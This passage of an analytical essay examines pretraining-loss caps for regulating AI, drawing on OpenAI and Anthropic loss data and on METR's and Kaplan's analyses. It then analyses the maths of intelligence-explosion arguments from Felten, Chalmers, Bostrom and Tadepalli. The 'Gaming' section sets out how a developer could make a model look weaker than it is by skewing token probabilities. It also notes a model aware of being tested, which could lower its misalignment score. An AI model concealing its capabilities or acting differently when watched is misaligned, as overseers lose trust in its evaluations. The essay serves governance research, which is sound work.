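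Regulators could avoid some of the trouble by publishing a dated list of caps, which they could enforce knowing only the order of the models. They would still need a view about the size of the steps to draw up the list. Pachocki's proposal doesn't need equal intervals, because his limits depend on progress in monitoring rather than dates, but people would have to know roughly which levels of loss are dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in the blog post that quotes Cotra, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

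### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

The graph shows 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR (2026), fits two straight lines to the results, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits put the recent decline at four to ten times the earlier rate, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

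The ratio of seven between the two rates changes with the scale, but not enough to remove the acceleration. If we take typical losses of 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it, the ratio is about 6.5 in perplexity. Measured by the share of avoidable loss removed each year, the ratio is about 9 with a floor of 0.50 and about 10 with a floor of 0.65.

METR thinks that loss probably reflects some aspects of intelligence, so capability indices might be expected to show a similar break. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows one, and METR does not conclude that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. If an index were just a smooth rescaling of loss, a sharp bend in loss would appear in the index at the same date, so the two seem to measure partly different things.

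In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that the difference might be that models also vary in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Progress of this kind can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between this kind of progress and reductions in loss has changed over time at OpenAI. METR presents this as one possible explanation and says that its notes get less review than its reports.

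The explanation fits the earlier years well. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. Someone who looked only at the loss would have seen almost no progress.

It is also unclear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. The steep line after February would then show a company catching up, a possibility gw thinks METR should have included in its report. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, an average of only about 0.04 a year. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but it is plausible, and anyone who extends the steep line in a forecast would have to rule it out.

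The measurements may also be flawed. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact. That is doubtful, according to the blog post that reports his concern, although OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of held-out data. The post also suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if the same text is divided into fewer tokens. If a new tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens, a model's loss would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 even if it predicted the whole text just as well. That increase is larger than the entire difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

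Anthropic has since published its own losses, which give weaker support for an acceleration. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. The company's strongest internal model reached 0.225 in November, so losses have fallen roughly twice as fast since April, at about 0.043 a year. METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, and thinks part of the reason may be that OpenAI's loss was unusually flat before 2026. The two companies' losses come from different texts, so the fact that Anthropic's are about a third the size of OpenAI's doesn't mean its models are three times as good at prediction.

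### Kaplan's counterexamples

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, the most serious being that it doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

机器之心 gives the figures behind this objection. The table lists them beside Epoch's public index, a check on Anthropic's own version. OpenAI and Anthropic used different texts, so losses are comparable only within each company.

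| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The two indices agree closely. Epoch's 90% ranges for GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4) and o3 (145.3 to 148.5) don't overlap, so there is little doubt about their order on its index.

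The models with nearly equal losses are a problem for both a speed limit and a cap based on loss. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in less than a year and gained about 20 points on each index, while the loss fell by 0.002. This would have counted as almost no progress under the speed limit, and any practical cap would have treated the two models alike.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, even though o3 is more capable, so a cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. No rescaling can fix this, because every increasing function of loss keeps GPT-4.5 below o3. METR's finding that loss accelerated while the indices didn't is a much smaller problem for caps, because loss and an index could show different rates of progress throughout 2026 and still rank every model the same way.

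In another reversal, Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 has a lower loss than its released model Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). The difference in scores is small enough that it might be noise.

A supporter of caps could reply that comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 is unfair, because OpenAI gave o3 far more of the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. GPT-4.5 might have scored higher than o3 with the same training. Loss does put GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both non-reasoning models, in the right order. If loss measures a model's potential, a cap that stops GPT-4.5 is sensible, since somebody might later train it further. This is a reasonable defence of stopping GPT-4.5, but it doesn't justify allowing o3.

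The defence also becomes weaker once a cap is in force. Kaplan expects developers who can't improve their pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models. Loss would not show the progress they made this way. He also thinks this route is more dangerous, because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audit of four related models, the ones with stronger pretraining had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to show awareness that it was being tested, and that alone could have lowered its score.

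### Gaming and unused progress

So far we have assumed that developers report losses honestly and try to make them low. Under a cap, they would have a reason to make them look high. Kaplan says they could do this at almost no cost, for example by changing how training winds down, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by making its product worse or lying about the results.

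Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the text. A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer picks one token in a hundred and trains the model to give those tokens one four-hundredth of the probability they should get. Each of them adds about 6 to the total loss, so the average loss rises by 0.06. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then appear to have a loss of 0.76.

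Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model briefly to bring out its hidden abilities. But Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have honest reasons to adopt an unusual tokenizer or train its models to predict several tokens at once. Gaming threatens caps in particular, because it can put models in the wrong order even when they have had the same reinforcement learning.

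Larsen and colleagues also worry about progress that developers make but don't use. Under a cap, companies could keep discovering better training methods. If someone stole these methods, or the companies abandoned the cap, models could improve very quickly. Lifting the cap in stages would make the jump smaller, but the unknown floor makes it difficult to decide how big the stages should be.

They nevertheless favour the proposal, even as a simple ban for the next few months on training models with lower perplexity. They think other ways of slowing development would be better, and that existing base models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They aren't very concerned that the floor is unknown, because they want development to slow down now wherever it is. They think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing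 companies, and they would want such a body to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability indices, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also mentions measurements other than perplexity. If each measure has its own limit, nobody has to convert one measure into another. For example, a minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, and a maximum index score of 145 would have stopped o3.

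## What rescaling can and cannot change in arguments about self-improving AI

Proposals to limit AI development have become more pressing because AI now helps to build its own successors. Felten doubted that this would lead to an explosion, because designing machines might be like playing chess. On the Princeton CITP blog, he put the idea into an equation in which a machine's performance as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. With I for intelligence and t for time, and leaving out a constant, it is:

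dI/dt = log I

At level I, each further unit of intelligence takes 1/log I units of time. Because the logarithm changes slowly, reaching a high level I takes about I/log I units of time in total, so intelligence at time t is roughly t log t. Felten called this growth "barely more than linear".

### The same machines on another scale

Suppose we measure the same machines by J = e^I. When I rises by a small amount, J rises by J times that amount, so dJ/dt is J log I. Since I is the logarithm of J, the equation becomes:

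dJ/dt = J log log J

An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate, but J's percentage rate is proportional to log log J, which keeps rising. J therefore eventually overtakes every exponential, growing roughly like t^t. In the table, the process starts at I = 10 and time is in years.

| Years elapsed | I | Growth of I per year | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.2 × 10^4 |
| 3.7 | 20 | 3.0 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
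| 6.9 | 30 | 3.4 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 9.7 | 40 | 3.7 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| 12.3 | 50 | 3.9 | 5.2 × 10^21 |

Felten's equation produces faster-than-exponential growth on the J scale, although he thought he had ruled out such growth in his previous post. The machines and the dates are the same in both columns, so describing growth as "barely more than linear" can't settle whether there is an explosion.

One consequence of Felten's equation doesn't depend on the scale. If the machine stopped contributing to its own design and progress continued at the initial pace, I would rise by 2.3 a year and J would grow exponentially at a constant rate. By the time I reaches 50, the self-improving machine is advancing 1.7 times as fast as it would at the initial pace, whether we use I or J. Few people would call a speed-up of 1.7 times in twelve years an explosion. Felten's conclusion is a reasonable reading of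 his equation, so the main question is whether the equation is right.

### What survives, and what chess leaves out

Some claims about self-improvement stay true when we replace every number on a scale of intelligence by an increasing function of it:

- One machine is better than another.
- A machine first does a given task, such as designing a working chip, on a certain date.
- Getting from one particular machine to the next takes a certain amount of research work or computing power.
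- Progress passes every finite level before some fixed date.

The last claim still holds after rescaling only if the new scale keeps finite levels finite and has no upper limit. Suppose a system's error rate starts at 5% and falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of cases per error rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite after five years, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes. Expected scores can hide a divergence, because as a player's rating rises to infinity, their expected score only approaches 100%.

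Chess tells us about half of the process. Computing power goes in and playing skill comes out, but better play doesn't produce more computing power. Self-improvement needs a second conversion, from design skill back into the resources that produce skill. Let C be effective computing power, meaning the power of the hardware multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, and suppose that design skill S equals log C, as in chess. Several kinds of growth are then possible:

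| What a machine with design skill S achieves | Equation | Growth of C |
|---|---|---|
| Adds S units of computing power a year | dC/dt = S | Roughly t log t |
| Grows C at a rate proportional to S | dC/dt = C × S | Exponential of an exponential |
| Grows C at a rate proportional to e^S | dC/dt = C × e^S | Infinite by a fixed date |

All three rows are consistent with the chess record, because in each one exponential growth in C gives linear growth in S. They give different dates for when the machines will reach a given amount of computing power, so no change of scale can turn one row into another. Felten's equation corresponds to the top row. He admitted that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but found it plausible from complexity theory, which studies how much more one can achieve with more computing resources. That theory could support the claim that design gets harder,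 but one would need a further argument to show that a better design adds only a fixed amount of computing power, since software improvements often save a percentage of whatever power one has.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defended Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument's crucial assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, "there will almost certainly be a rescaled intelligence measure" on which it fails.

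Suppose successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each creates a successor ten times as intelligent, so the thesis holds. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%, so the thesis fails, and an opponent could cite this as evidence of diminishing returns.

Chalmers dealt with this by considering only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. He also suggested defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, machines would reach that level in 49 generations. This makes the argument valid, but it relies heavily on intuition. We must find it intuitive that a machine rated at 100 times human intelligence is impressive, and that successive 10% gains are equally demanding.

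Diminishing returns aren't always a product of the scale, though. Chalmers considers gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. A series of machines that starts at 100 and improves at these rates never gets past about 121. If a machine rated 122 is possible, none of these machines will match it, and taking logarithms or exponentials won't change that. The machines rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on also have shrinking percentage gains, but they eventually pass any level. An opponent of Chalmers therefore has to show that the improvements stay below some limit, not just that the percentages fall.

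Chalmers also restated his argument by replacing intelligence with two other abilities. G is any ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of G, and H is an ability we care about. He requires that a large enough increase in G can always produce some increase in H. This link still holds after rescaling because it involves no comparison of amounts. But his formal condition on G still requires ratios of G to carry over from designer to design, so G could meet the condition when its logarithm does not.

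Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by observing that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer rather than nothing important. Thorstad replies that it isn't obvious the difference in ability was small. This is a fair complaint about scale, since without a unit of design ability we could equally take the computer as proof that Turing's ability was enormous. Thorstad's other objection, which doesn't depend on a scale, is that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern will hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

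### Bostrom and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple model of growth in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of it a unit of improvement takes. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow faster once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, a point that *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, calls the crossover.

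Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. The units matter because recalcitrance is effort per unit of intelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, recalcitrance is 1/I, so improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. With O for optimization power, the same process looks like this on other scales:

| Scale | Equation | Recalcitrance as the system improves |
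|---|---|---|
| I | dI/dt = O × I | Falls |
| L = log I | dL/dt = O | Stays constant |
| M = log L | dM/dt = O / L | Rises |

Someone who says recalcitrance is falling has therefore said nothing definite about the machines until they name a scale. Benthall's own alternative has the same weakness. Benthall shows that if effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a straight line, and concludes that there would be no explosion. But if we rescale intelligence by taking its exponential, that straight line becomes exponential growth, which counts as an explosion in Benthall's version of Bostrom's model.

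Benthall has a better argument about prediction, a skill that any intelligent system needs. A system can't improve its calculations beyond perfect accuracy or run faster than its hardware allows, and it can't collect new data just by rewriting its own code. These limits apply to what a machine can do, so they hold on any scale for measuring intelligence. But the argument doesn't show how far today's systems are from these limits, and a system with access to laboratories and chip factories could get around some of them.

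Bostrom's example leads to infinite intelligence in 18 months. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in the first 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months. These growth figures depend on the scale, but the 18-month date doesn't, as long as the new scale meets the conditions above. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom, notes that he meant the equations "for illustration only" and expected physical limits to stop the growth. Bostrom also doubted that a single number would tell us much, remarking that if we learned that an AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

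### Thorstad's growth assumptions

Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to require a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence, and distinguishes two meanings of "accelerating growth". Going from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is steady growth in relative terms, but accelerating growth in absolute terms. Both descriptions depend on the scale, since taking logarithms turns the sequence into equal steps. Thorstad rightly treats growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date as a different and much stronger assumption.

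One of Thorstad's arguments against such growth repeats Felten's comparison on a larger scale. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought at most linear gains in performance. Thorstad invites opponents to name a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential growth, and says that nobody has. Exponentiated chess ratings already showed such growth, and METR's time horizons have since provided another example. Thorstad could reply that opponents must also explain why a larger number on their metric should mean a proportionately greater ability to design AI. That is a reasonable requirement, but Elo ratings don't meet it either.

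Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks depends less on the choice of scale, because speed can be measured with a clock. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time can become instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace rose eighteenfold. The measure of effort is clear, but we still have to decide what counts as an equal step of progress. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors added each year rose about three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's figures show that each doubling took more research effort, but not whether the better chips were worth the extra effort to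 the people designing the next ones.

### Work needed and work supplied

We can avoid choosing a size for the steps by comparing the research work each step needs with the work the resulting system supplies. Yudkowsky described the issue similarly, as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Suppose that AI does all the research, that the first system does as much work in a year as 1,000 researchers, and that each new system does twice as much as the last. In one case, each step needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, and in the other, 2.5 times as much.

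| Step | Work supplied per year | Work needed, first case | Time taken | Work needed, second case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 9 months | 2,500 | 15 months |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,250 | 7 months | 6,250 | 19 months |
| 4 | 8,000 | 3,375 | 5 months | 15,625 | 23 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the supply of work grows faster than the need for it, and if this continued without limit, the machines would complete infinitely many steps in four years. In the second, every step takes longer than the one before. The table doesn't include any measure of intelligence, so rescaling intelligence can't change it.

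Economists summarise this comparison with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the supply of automated research work doubles when all the research done so far doubles. The first case has an r of about 1.7 and the second about 0.76. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows why r doesn't need a natural unit of technology. In Tadepalli's model, the level of AI technology is A, research output is R, and progress follows this equation:

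dA/dt = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The amount of research work that a computer can do is proportional to A^η. The relevant return is then:

r = λη / β

Suppose λ is 1, η is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. If we square every value of A, η falls to 0.3 and β to 0.25, but r is still 1.2. Exponentiating A would change the form of the equation but not whether A becomes infinite by a fixed date. In this model, A does so exactly when the smaller of two such returns is above 1.

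The unit of work is also a problem, because counting a better system as some number of ordinary researchers requires a rate for converting quality into quantity, and for some tasks there may not be one. One of Felten's readers asked on the Princeton CITP blog why it isn't an explosion if machines stop "growing up" and start "growing out", since we could make endless copies of a machine. Copies do add research work, but Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

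Tadepalli therefore measures capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 for both. These are better units than points of intelligence, but the share of tasks still depends on how one divides research into tasks.

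### Recent estimates

In 2025 people had little idea how large r was. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses r as its measure of returns to research, but warns that good estimates for the most advanced AI are hard to get. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, lets its parameter for returns to software research range from 0.14 to 1, and its parameter for ideas getting harder to find range from 0.1 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an r anywhere from 0.14 to 10.

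*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in this range and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Rescaling doesn't change this forecast if we rescale today's trend too.

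Tadepalli's estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. For the capability estimate, Tadepalli converts METR's time horizons into a share of tasks by assuming that, among long tasks, the share longer than a given length falls by the same factor each time that length doubles. This doesn't require a two-hour task to be twice as hard as a one-hour task. The estimate therefore depends on how the lengths of real research tasks are distributed, not on whether the axis is labelled in minutes or in logarithms.

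The efficiency estimate matters more, because efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Researchers measure efficiency progress by how much the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, and this measure also doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence. But estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. So even without the problem of scale, the evidence doesn't settle whether Felten was right.

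Other obstacles could matter even if r is above 1. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of it would prevent an explosion. They also note that training a new model can take three months or more. In the faster case in the table of research work, the sixth step would take less than three months, so by then developers would have to shorten training or improve a model without training a new one.
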